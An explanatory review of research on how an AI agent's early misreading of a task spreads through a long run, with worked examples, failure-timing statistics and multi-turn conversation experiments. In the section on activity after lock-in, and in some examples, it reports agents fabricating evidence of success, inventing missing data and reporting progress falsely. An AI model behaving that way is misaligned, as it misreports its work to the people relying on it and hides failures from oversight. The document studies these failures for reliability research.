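# How an early misreading spreads through an AI agent's long task

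## What a misreading is and how an agent's run can be built on it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. People use agents to repair software, analyse data and handle office work. One task can take dozens or hundreds of actions, and nobody watches each one. An agent that misunderstands its task near the start can then take many steps that each make sense given the misunderstanding. It produces consistent, often competent work that fulfils the wrong request. This is hard to spot because the usual signs of trouble, such as error messages and contradictions, may appear late or not at all.

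### The agent loop

Agents from different companies run on much the same cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a text for the model: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, facts about the computer such as the current folder, and finally the user's request. The model then writes either a closing message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the tool call, adds the output to the end of the text and sends the whole text back to the model. The cycle ends when the model writes a message without a tool call.

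The documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on Claude models, gives a short example. A user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. Claude runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads the source and test files, edits the source, runs the tests again and reports that all three pass. Each pass through the cycle is a step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides a step into a thought, an action and an observation, which is the result that comes back. The full sequence of steps on one task is a run, or trajectory.

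A model's context is the text it can see when it chooses its next step. Bolin explains that Codex keeps its requests stateless, so the harness resends the history every time, and each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same arrangement for the company's Copilot command-line agent. The history includes the model's earlier reasoning, its tool requests and their results. A conclusion that the model wrote at step 2 is therefore normally still in its context at step 20, alongside the user's request. Codex labels the items in a prompt by type and source, and the model's messages carry less weight than the user's, but the labels that Bolin describes do not record whether anyone checked the assumptions inside an item.

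### What counts as a misreading

A misreading is a wrong interpretation of what the user asked for, or of a fact the task depends on, that the agent treats as settled. A wrong guess is not a misreading if the agent writes it down and asks the user to confirm it, because the question is still open.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a misread request. Someone asks a database agent to show "churned users", meaning customers who have left, without saying how the company defines them. The agent counts everyone who has not logged in for 30 days. The company uses a different definition, and the agent never finds out.

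*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,794 runs by command-line coding agents, includes a good example of a misread fact. One agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, it ran a command to move into the repository's folder. The command failed but printed nothing, so the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. No error message appeared until step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to a repository that was not there.

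*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells a stranger case from a simulated software company. The agent had to get a repository's location from a colleague named Alex Turner. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Waiting would have been reasonable if Alex had received the question.

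Several other failures can look like a misreading from the outside. One is forgetting, in which the agent reads an instruction correctly but later loses track of it. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe a shopping agent that filtered for new goods, as the user wanted, but after a long stretch of browsing added a "Renewed" item to the cart. The instruction was still in that agent's context, but in other runs it is gone, because the harness replaces old history with a summary when the context fills up. Anthropic warns that specific early instructions may not survive this. Better memory would help in both situations, but it wouldn't help an agent that misread the request, because that agent still remembers its misreading.

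Drift is also different from a misreading. Rahman and colleagues have separate categories for an agent that misunderstood the goal and an agent that wandered from it into irrelevant actions. A drifting agent's late steps do not fit its early ones, whereas the steps that follow a misreading fit together from start to finish but do not fit the request.

A run can also fail because the agent lacks skill. Zhao and colleagues attributed about a third of the decisive errors in failed runs to a lack of competence, meaning that the agent did not know the subject or the tool, or chose a sensible approach but could not carry it out. An agent with a misreading may have all the skill the task needs but apply it to the wrong job.

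Some errors are isolated slips, such as a mistyped command or a wrong option. Usually the computer rejects the command, the agent fixes it at the next step, and nothing later depends on it. But the boundary between slips and misreadings is not perfectly sharp. In another of Wang, Bai and colleagues' examples, an agent builds an early table and leaves out the filter that removes deleted records. The omission is a slip, but every later analysis reuses the table as if it were correct, so the rest of the run proceeds as it would after a misreading.

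Most studies of agent failure do not separate misread requests from wrong beliefs about the environment, meaning the files, programs and services the agent works with. The largest category in Zhao and colleagues' study, "false premise", accounts for 30.7% of decisive errors and covers unverified assumptions about either the task or the environment. Wang, Bai and colleagues also put false assumptions that conflict with the task in the same category as those that conflict with what the agent observed. Rahman and colleagues defined the two kinds of mistake separately, but the two models they used to sort mistakes agreed poorly on the fine categories (a kappa of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give) and much better on ten broad families (0.66). The researchers therefore draw conclusions only about families, and the family for reasoning errors includes both misread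 goals and false assumptions.

So the published percentages cover both, and it remains uncertain how often agents misread the request itself. Rahman and colleagues' data suggest that benchmarks may be a poor place to measure this. Their categories included one for agents that guess at an ambiguous instruction when they should have asked, but the judge models put none of the 6,967 mistakes they classified in it. Benchmark tasks tend to come with full instructions and an automatic test, which may leave agents little to ask about.

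Pooling different kinds of misreading is tolerable for studying how an error spreads, since a false premise causes harm in the same way whatever it is about. It is more of a problem for prevention, because an agent can find out which folder it is in with one command, but to learn what the user meant it often has to ask the user or find a document that settles the point.

### A worked example

The following example is invented. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, sketch a similar one in a sentence.

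A company's fiscal year starts on 1 April, so its first quarter (Q1) runs from April to June. In July a manager asks an agent for a report on Q1 revenue by region, with charts and a short summary. At step 1 the agent lists the tables in the sales database. At step 2 it writes in its thought that Q1 means January to March and sets the start and end dates to match. The run then continues as follows.

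| Step | What the agent does | Why this is right if Q1 means January to March |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Queries the database for sales dated 1 January to 31 March | The filter covers the quarter exactly |
| 9 | Saves the result as a table named "q1_revenue" | The name describes the contents |
| 13 | Writes and runs a test that every date in the table falls in those three months | The test would catch stray rows, and it passes |
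| 18 to 24 | Draws charts by region and by month from the saved table | The charts agree with the table |
| 30 | Writes a summary with the Q1 total and the fastest-growing region | The figures agree with the charts |

The manager has received an accurate report on the wrong quarter. It covers January to March, which the company calls the fourth quarter of the previous fiscal year. Comparing each row of this table with the row above it doesn't reveal the error, and the sums are correct.

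Testing the query at step 13 was reasonable, but the agent wrote the test from the same reading of Q1 that it used for the query, so a pass shows only that the query did what the agent intended. If the query had accidentally included some sales from April, the test would have failed, and the agent would have removed the only rows in the table that the manager wanted.

Step 2 leads to the same useless report whatever the agent could have known, but Rahman and colleagues count a step as wrong only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time. If the agent had already opened a file that gave the company's accounting calendar, step 2 was the first mistake of the run. If the calendar was in a settings table that the agent could have opened but didn't, step 2 would probably still count, since Rahman and colleagues have a category for acting without gathering the needed evidence. If no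 source within the agent's reach mentioned fiscal years, the request was underspecified, meaning it left out something the agent needed in order to know what the manager wanted. That case is closer to what Wang, Wen and colleagues call a specification fault, where the brief itself was defective and the agent could not have known.

Engineers who study dependable computing already have terms for this chain, which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out in 2004 in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A fault causes an error, an error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure occurs when the service the user receives departs from correct service. In the example, the fault is the choice at step 2 (or the gap in the request), the error is the wrong dates in the context and the saved table, and the failure occurs when the manager gets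 the report.

Many errors never become failures, and this one didn't have to. Fixing it at step 3 means changing two dates, but by step 30 it means redoing the query, table, test, charts and summary. Gulati and colleagues have measured how the value of a correction changes over a run. An error as early as step 2 is not surprising, since the median decisive error in Zhao and colleagues' failed runs came at step 7.

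### Why better steps do not cure a misreading

People often treat each step of a long task as a separate chance to go wrong. If a task needs *N* steps and each one is right with probability *p*, independently of the rest, then all of them are right with probability *p*<sup>*N*</sup>. At 99% reliability per step, 100 steps all succeed about 37% of the time, and Wang, Wen and colleagues note that the probability drops below one half at 69 steps. Under this model, the remedy is to make each step more reliable. At 99.9% per step, 100 steps all succeed about 90% of the time.

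That remedy does not fix a misreading. Suppose a run has a 10% chance of being based on a misreading that nobody corrects, and that every such run fails. The chance of success is then 0.9 × *p*<sup>*N*</sup>, which can never exceed 90%.

| Reliability of each step | Success over 100 steps, slips only | Success with a 10% chance of an uncorrected misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 81% |
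| 99.99% | 99% | 89% |
| 100% | 100% | 90% |

In the top row, slips cause nearly all the failures, and removing the misreadings would raise the success rate by about four percentage points. In the third row, about 11% of runs fail, but slips alone would have caused only 1% to fail. If models carry out steps more reliably but don't get better at understanding requests, misreadings will cause a growing share of failures.

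The 10% is how often the agent misreads a task multiplied by how often a misreading goes uncorrected. An agent that misreads one task in five, but has half of those misreadings corrected in time, ends up at the same 10%. The ceiling therefore rises if the agent misreads less or if someone or something catches more of the misreadings.

Real runs do not follow either formula closely, partly because steps are not independent. In Rahman and colleagues' software-engineering runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For computer-use tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. This fits the idea that one error causes the next, but it does not prove it. Hard tasks produce more errors at every step, and Wang, Wen and colleagues caution that task difficulty may explain part of such patterns.

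Agents also recover from some errors, which *p*<sup>*N*</sup> leaves out. Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate the effect of recovery with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed for good. A contaminated run has something false in its state that later steps may use. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. If contaminated runs never recover, only about 10% of all runs get through 100 steps without failing for good. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% do. Wang, Wen and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, so the percentages don't describe any real agent. But the model shows that recovery can greatly increase the share of runs that avoid permanent failure, even when errors enter at the same rate.

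## When the first wrong step comes and what causes it

The damage from a misreading depends partly on how early it occurs in a run and how long it goes unnoticed. Zhao and colleagues measured both in coding agents that work through a command line, typing commands and reading the output. The agents attempted tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark where each task has an instruction, an isolated computer and an automatic test. The test checks only the computer's final state, so a failing score doesn't show where the run went wrong.

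### How the researchers dated an error

The study covers 21 agents, each pairing one of seven models with one of three harnesses. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 Coder, Kimi K2 and Devstral 2. About 71% of the runs came from the public collection behind *CodeTracer* (2026), a system that traces coding agents' failures to the stage where they began. Zhao and colleagues generated the rest. They discarded runs that crashed or timed out and kept only tasks that allowed a comparison across all 21 agents. That left 1,794 runs on 89 tasks, and 1,184 of those runs failed.

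Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run, and two people then read the run, checked the evidence and settled the labels. In each failed run they marked three points:

- The decisive error is the error that determined the failure. The annotators chose it with hindsight, and the agent may have made other errors before it.
- Lock-in is the point after which the annotators saw no successful recovery. Recovery may still have been possible.
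- The first visible sign is the earliest outward evidence of the error, such as an error message. It can come before or after lock-in.

The annotators agreed very closely on these points (a weighted kappa of at least 0.94), but the shared draft may have made their answers more similar.

### How early the decisive error came

Half of the failed runs had reached their decisive error by step 7, lock-in by about step 12 and a first visible sign by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error typically came about a quarter of the way through.

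Zhao and colleagues report a median recovery window of only one step, even though the medians of 7 and 12 are five steps apart. Both figures can be right, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the differences. Five invented runs show how this can happen.

| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Recovery window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step 3 | Step 3 | 0 steps |
| B | Step 5 | Step 12 | 7 steps |
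| C | Step 7 | Step 20 | 13 steps |
| D | Step 11 | Step 11 | 0 steps |
| E | Step 20 | Step 21 | 1 step |
| Median | Step 7 | Step 12 | 1 step |

The real windows were similarly uneven. In 39% of failed runs, lock-in came at the same step as the decisive error, leaving no time for a correction. In 44% the window lasted three steps or more, and in 239 runs, about a fifth, it lasted more than ten. Only 17% of runs had a window of one or two steps, so the median describes few of them well.

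The same caution applies to the delay before a visible sign, which Zhao and colleagues put at around ten steps. That figure comes from comparing the medians of 7 and 16, and the second covers only the runs that showed a sign. The typical delay within a single run could be shorter or longer.

### A change of directory that silently failed

In the run where an agent built a website in the wrong folder, the three points are far apart. At step 2, the agent ran a command to find a hidden folder named .git, which marks the top of a repository, and move there. The command printed nothing, which usually means success on a command line, so the agent assumed it had worked. But the command would also have printed nothing if the search had found no such folder, because the agent would then have stayed in its current folder.

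At step 6 the agent tried to set up a branch, which is a separate line of work within a repository, and started on the site. The annotators placed lock-in here because the agent never again questioned where it was. The first visible sign of the mistake came at step 23, when git, the program that manages the repository, returned an error message. This was 21 steps after the decisive error and 17 after lock-in.

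The mistake at step 6 was reversible. The agent could have checked its location with one command at any time, and even at step 23 a person could probably have moved the finished pages to the right place. Lock-in refers to the agent's later behavior, and a different agent, or the same one with a hint, might have recovered from the same position.

### What agents did after lock-in

In 18% of failed runs the agent gave up soon after lock-in, and in the other 82% it kept working. Zhao and colleagues sorted the runs by the activity that took up most of the remaining steps.

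| Main activity after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents used the most steps when they tried to repair the wrong problem. In these runs the agent noticed that something was wrong but misdiagnosed the cause, so its repairs were plausible but didn't work. Giving such an agent more steps is unlikely to help. *CodeTracer* likewise reports that extra steps mostly prolonged unproductive loops.

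Fabrication was more common than the table suggests, because it also occurred alongside other activities. The agent invented evidence of success at some point in 26% of failed runs. Most of this fabrication (84%) began at or after lock-in, so Zhao and colleagues regard it as a response to failure rather than a cause. Anyone reading such a run backward from the end would encounter the false report of success first.

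Errors were also common in successful runs, 71% of which included at least one recovery. These recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for recovery attempts in failed runs. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). But in 92% of successful runs, the agent responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of failed runs.

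That gap is large, but part of it may come from how it was measured. In a failed run, a response counts only if it comes before lock-in, and the first visible sign often came after lock-in. A successful run has no lock-in, so the agent has the whole run to respond. The comparison therefore can't show how many failed runs would have succeeded if the agent had paid more attention to errors.

### What caused the decisive errors

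Zhao and colleagues gave each decisive error one cause from a list of nine.

| Group | Cause | What the agent did or met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | False premise | Acted on an unverified assumption about the task or environment | 30.7% |
| Epistemic | Specification neglect | Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Epistemic | Output misreading | Misinterpreted a command's output or an error message | 4.4% |
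| Epistemic | Ignored signal | Carried on despite evidence against its assumption | 4.1% |
| Epistemic | Premature action | Acted before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Competence | Knowledge gap | Lacked knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Competence | Capability limitation | Chose a reasonable strategy but could not carry it out | 8.8% |
| Environment | Environment blocker | Met an obstacle outside its control | 8.8% |
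| Environment | Other | Fitted none of the other causes | 0.6% |

The epistemic group makes up 57.9% of decisive errors. Zhao and colleagues use the term for cases where the agent had access to the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misinterpreted it. Not all of these are misreadings. False premises and misread output fit the definition of a misreading best, and together they account for about 35%. Specification neglect fits only partly, since it includes agents that understood a requirement and later forgot it.

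One false premise came from misreading an accurate error message. The agent had to create a shared folder at /srv/shared and set rules for who could use it. It ran its command with sudo, a program that many computers use to run commands with administrator rights, and got an error saying that sudo could not be found. The error meant only that sudo was not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder.

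The run contained good evidence against that conclusion. At step 2 the agent combined two commands so that the second would run only if the first succeeded. The first created /srv/shared, and the second used sudo. The only error came from sudo, so the first command had worked and the folder already existed. The agent nevertheless built a substitute folder inside its home folder, applied the access rules there and checked them. Like the date test in the Q1 example, the check passed, because the rules were all in place, but they were on the wrong folder.

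Epistemic errors were the largest group for all 21 agents, accounting for 44% to 80% of failures. If more capable agents mainly made fewer competence errors, a larger share of their remaining failures should be epistemic, but the study shows no clear pattern of this kind. GPT-5 in the OpenHands harness had the highest pass rate (45%), and 51% of its failures were epistemic, compared with 57% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the MiniSWE harness, which had the lowest pass rate (19%). This is a weak test because all the agents failed more than half of their tasks.

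### How agents misread requests

Wang, Bai and colleagues separate misread requests from other false premises more clearly in HORIZON, their benchmark for studying how failures change as tasks get longer. They sort failures into seven categories: environment problems, instruction errors, false assumptions, planning errors, forgetting, memory limits and accumulated earlier errors. They divide instruction errors into two kinds.

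An ill-defined instruction leaves the goal unclear or asks for something impossible. The request for "churned users" is unclear because it leaves out the company's definition. In another case, a user asks a web agent for a product detail that the website does not have, and the agent makes up a plausible value instead of reporting that the detail is missing.

An agent can partly understand an instruction that contains all the necessary words but miss one that changes the meaning. For example, a robot told to put a block in the "mismatching" bowl puts it in the bowl of the same colour. The robot chooses the right object and the right kind of action, so most of what it does looks correct.

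The file-permission example falls between the two kinds. A user asks an agent to change the permissions on some files "except those of mine", and the agent changes the permissions on everything. Wang, Bai and colleagues call the exception ambiguous because the agent first has to work out which files are the user's. But the agent applied no exception at all, rather than choosing a doubtful reading of it.

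Variants of this task also appear in two other categories, false assumptions and planning errors. In the first, the agent guesses which files belong to the user without checking who owns them. In the second, it makes the blanket change before identifying the files it should leave alone. The categories overlap on purpose, so one run can belong to several. This helps in diagnosing a single run, but readers can't tell from the category totals how many failures began with a misread request.

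The choice of tasks makes HORIZON even less suitable for estimating that number. For the web and operating-system tasks, Wang, Bai and colleagues started with tasks that GPT-5-mini always solved and made them longer. This selection ensured that the original tasks were solvable, but it would also have excluded any request that GPT-5-mini tended to misread.

In HORIZON, Wang, Bai and colleagues classify instruction errors and false assumptions as failures that also occur in short tasks, while forgetting, memory limits and accumulated errors belong mainly to long ones. A misreading can therefore occur in a short task too, but a long task gives the agent more steps to build on it.

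### Root causes in deep-research agents

A deep-research agent answers a question by searching the web over many steps and combining what it finds. Its mistakes rarely produce an error message, because a web page about the wrong person still loads normally.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, examined 2,790 runs by agents built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They divided each run into stretches of work with a single aim, such as a search or a comparison, and annotators marked the stretches that contained harmful errors. Errors appeared in 2.9% of search stretches, compared with 60.5% of stretches where the agent decided between candidates and 51.8% of those where it wrote the final answer. Part of this contrast comes from the definition of an error, which excluded failed searches and tentative guesses, so an error usually required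 the agent to commit to something.

In one run, the agent had to identify a snooker match from a long list of conditions and add up the points. Early on, it settled on the final of the 2021 UK Championship before checking most of the conditions. One condition concerned the year the loser turned professional. The agent found a year that fit, but it was the year the winner turned professional. It then looked into the match's referee when it should have reopened the search for the match. The mix-up between winner and loser is the easiest error to see, but the agent would have had no reason to look up that player if it had not already chosen the wrong match.

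Gaps in evidence were the most common fault across the 2,790 runs. Misinterpreting conditions and clinging to an early idea were rarer, but runs with these faults were more likely to fail. The faults may not have caused the failures, since harder questions could produce both. Even among successful runs, 36.9% contained at least one error.

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for the root cause of wrong answers, defined as the earliest step that led to the final failure. They used 50 questions with short, definite answers and had a language model choose among four causes: an unsupported claim, an action that departed from the question, a neglected condition, and a failure to use important evidence. For most of the six agents, the most common root cause was an unsupported claim in a summary the agent wrote partway through its research. Such a claim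 is a wrong belief about the facts rather than a misreading of the question.

Agents in these runs also overlooked parts of the question, and did so more often than they pursued a different one. The five agents whose plans were visible never acted on 4% to 28% of the user's conditions, depending on the agent, while 0.4% to 3.9% of their planned actions clearly departed from the question.

Zhan and colleagues found that only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions rested on an earlier false claim. These low figures do not rule out early errors spreading widely, because they leave out false claims that rest on other false claims, which the researchers traced separately. All these percentages also come from questions chosen to provoke errors. Three quarters of the full set of 100 were questions that had produced the most unsupported or misdirected work in trials with two other agents, and the rest were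 designed to have no correct answer.

### Why studies place the first error at different points

Measurements of other tasks give mixed evidence on whether agents generally go wrong early, as a median of step 7 might suggest. Rahman and colleagues marked the first mistake in runs from three kinds of task for their benchmark, TRAVERSE.

| Study | Task | Error marked | Median position | Median length of failed runs |
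|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Command-line tasks | Decisive error | Step 7 | 27 steps |
| Rahman and colleagues | Command-line tasks | First mistake | Step 7 | 24 steps |
| Rahman and colleagues | Software repair | First mistake | Step 14 | 23 steps |
| Rahman and colleagues | Biological data analysis | First mistake | Step 2.5 | 9.5 steps |

Rahman and colleagues number steps from 0, so their step 7 is the eighth step of the run. In software repair, the typical first mistake came well past the halfway point. The position of the first mistake also varied widely within each kind of task, so always guessing the median step would usually be wrong.

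The definition was the same for software repair and command-line work, so it can't explain the difference between them. A likely reason is how agents approach each task. An agent repairing software often spends many steps reading code before it changes anything, and Rahman and colleagues do not count passive reading as a mistake. A command-line agent may install a program or create a folder almost at once, so it can make a mistake that counts much sooner.

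Both studies drew on the *CodeTracer* collection and included five of the same models, so their matching figures for command-line tasks are not independent confirmation. The match is also slightly odd, because a run's first mistake cannot come after its decisive error. In the same set of runs, the first mistakes should therefore tend to come earlier.

However, the two studies used different sets of runs. Zhao and colleagues dated a decisive error in every failed run. Rahman and colleagues found that about 43% of the failed runs in their whole collection failed gradually, without one identifiable mistake, and left these out of their figures for first mistakes. If they are right about those runs, Zhao and colleagues may have dated a decisive error in some runs that didn't have one.

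The definition used can also change which step counts as the first error, even when everyone agrees about what happened. Suppose that in the Q1 example nothing the agent could access at step 2 mentioned fiscal years, but at step 10 the agent received the company's accounting calendar and ignored it. Under Rahman and colleagues' rule, the first mistake is at step 10, because the choice at step 2 was reasonable given the evidence available then. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instead uses a counterfactual definition, the earliest step that directly caused the failure. That would be step 2, because using the correct dates there would have saved the report. Annotators apply this definition using the record of the run and do not have to rerun it with the step corrected.

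Early errors may also be under-reported. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes an automatic tool for finding the error that caused a coding agent to fail. The tool located 54% to 57% of errors in the middle of a run, but only 19% to 26% of those in the first fifth. In some of the early cases, the agent misframed the problem before changing any code. Such a run has no visible change from good work to bad, and the tool tended to pick a later step where the effects were more obvious. Human annotators who start from a model's draft could make the same mistake, which would make the first error appear to come later than it did.

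Deep-research agents can go wrong early or late in a run. In the failed runs that Wang, Feng and colleagues studied, first errors were concentrated at the very beginning and the very end. Zhan and colleagues traced chains of dependent errors in three systems. In Google's Gemini and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the run, while in an open-source agent from Salesforce, more than 40% of errors came in the last third.

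Newer models have overtaken all seven in Zhao and colleagues' study, and there are few recent measurements. Rahman and colleagues' biology runs include some later models, such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the first mistake came early in those runs. But that result comes from only 38 failed runs, which include older models too. In a test on 20 questions, Zhan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the Salesforce agent and changed nothing else. Their measure of errors spreading late in the run fell only from 43.4% to 42.7%. This suggests that the timing of errors depends partly on the system around the model, although both models are now old too.

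## How an agent's earlier output holds it to its first reading

The original request normally stays in an agent's context, so the agent could notice a misreading at any step. But the context also contains the agent's earlier output, which supports the reading the agent has already chosen.

### How written text shapes the next choice

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks one, usually one of the most likely. Training leads the model to give higher probabilities to tokens that fit the preceding text.

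Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, use a formula that separates understanding a request from carrying it out:

*P*(*R* | *C*) = Σ<sub>*I*</sub> *P*(*R* | *I*) × *P*(*I* | *C*)

Here *C* is the context, *I* is one possible meaning of the request and *R* is the model's response. The last term is the weight the model gives to that meaning, and the term before it is the chance of the response if the user meant that. The formula is a simplification, since a model doesn't have to settle on a meaning before it writes. But it shows that the agent's earlier output, as part of *C*, changes the weights on the possible meanings.

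In the Q1 example, suppose (with invented numbers) that at step 2 the model gives a weight of 70% to January to March and 30% to the company's fiscal quarter. The agent then writes that Q1 means January to March, without mentioning the 30% doubt. At step 3, a query for April sales would contradict that sentence, so the weight on January to March might rise to 95%. The query at step 5, the table at step 9 and the test at step 13 all add text that fits only this reading. By then the weight is close to 100%, although the agent has learned nothing new about what the manager meant.

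The same process helps an agent that read the request correctly. If an agent reopened every decision at every step, it would struggle to finish a long task.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

Most of the evidence comes from conversations, where researchers can control how much a model knows when it first commits to an answer. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 complete requests from existing benchmarks into short pieces. In one request, a school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get 60. The split version first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rates and the target one per message.

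For most tasks, GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. A conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the user had no pieces left to reveal. The tests covered 15 models and six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries, with ten runs for each request.

Every model did worse when the request arrived in pieces, scoring on average 39% lower than on complete requests. Little of this drop came from information lost in the splitting, since the models kept 95% of their score when they received all the pieces as a list in one message. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request into two pieces was enough to lower scores.

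Laban and Hayashi divide the loss into two parts. Aptitude is the 90th-percentile score across a model's ten runs on a request, and unreliability is the gap between that score and the 10th-percentile score. Splitting requests lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%, so the models could often still solve a split request, but their results varied much more from run to run. An early guess that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong would produce this pattern, but so could other kinds of randomness. Reducing the randomness in the models' word choice did not remove the unreliability. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 points on complete requests and about 30 on split ones.

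Models did worse when they answered early. In programming and maths, conversations where the model first offered a full answer in the first fifth of the turns scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 where it waited until the last fifth. The comparison was uncontrolled, because the models chose when to answer and may have waited more often on requests they handle well. Still, the final answers suggest that models kept parts of their early guesses. Even correct final programs were 27% longer than the correct programs the models wrote from complete requests.

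The researchers also tried restating the request, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on four of the tasks.

| How the request arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then all pieces restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

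A full restatement at the end recovered about half of the loss. In both the second and last rows, the model answers a message that contains every piece, but the scores in the last row are 14 to 18 points lower. Something earlier in the conversation was still lowering them. The user's earlier messages agreed with the restatement, so the model's own earlier answers are the more likely cause, but this experiment doesn't isolate them.

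### Whether the early assumption is the real mistake

Liu and colleagues found the same drop in performance but explain it differently. They argue that guessing is a reasonable response to an incomplete request, because training rewards helpful answers and often penalises evasive ones, and users typically expect a provisional answer rather than a string of questions. In their view, performance drops because the simulated users never object to a wrong assumption. They only supply the next piece of the request, and the model can take this as confirmation.

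One proposed remedy is a second model, called a mediator, that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The assistant then answers the rewritten request without seeing the conversation. The mediator follows rules that another model derived by comparing failed conversations with complete versions of the same requests.

| Model | Complete request | Split request | Split request, rewritten |
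|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

Rewriting recovered 55% to 62% of the loss. But a memory tool that stores facts from the conversation and retrieves them later raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5, so forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem.

But the rewriting experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it removes the assistant's earlier answers along with the user's scattered messages. One of the mediator's rules is to take details only from the user and ignore the AI's responses. The gain could come from a clearer request, from the absence of wrong answers, or from both. A more direct test would use simulated users who object to wrong assumptions, but Liu and colleagues did not run one.

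They also argue that larger models can't solve the problem because the context lacks the information needed to work out what the user wants. That is true in the early turns, but by the last turn the user has supplied every piece, and models do well when given the same pieces in a single message. This supports Laban and Hayashi's claim that models fail to use information they already have. The criticism of the simulated users is fair, since an attentive person would probably object to some of the wrong answers. However, an agent working alone is closer to the simulation, because nobody is there to object.

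### Deleting the model's earlier replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect of a model's own replies more directly. They first repeated the split-request test on five models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and all five still did worse on split requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, Luna's score fell by 0.137 and Grok's by 0.164, while the older GPT-4o's fell by 0.193.

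The researchers then took the finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last reply again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, recovering only about 15% of the average loss from splitting the requests.

That average is small because large effects in both directions partly cancel out. On pass-or-fail tasks, 303 of 595 failures became successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Removing the replies helped most on tasks where the model had to write calls to other software (a gain of 0.223). It hurt in programming (a loss of 0.133), perhaps because earlier drafts of a program contain work worth keeping.

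Some of these results would have changed anyway, because a model can give a different answer when it tries again. To check this, Li and colleagues also regenerated the last reply with the history unchanged, using 40 selected conversations with a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. Removing the earlier replies beat this plain retry by 0.358. In a separate comparison of 264 conversations, replacing each earlier reply with a single "Acknowledged" worked no better than repeating the word to match the original reply's length, so the gain did not come from shortening the history.

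They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting the request had lowered the score. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing. The harmful replies were only slightly more likely to come early, so deleting a model's first guess does not reliably fix the problem. They identified the harmful replies only by trying each replacement and scoring the outcome.

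Removing the model's earlier replies recovered much less of the loss than rewriting did. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different sets of models, but it suggests that scattered requirements cause trouble even without those replies. This gives Liu and colleagues some support.

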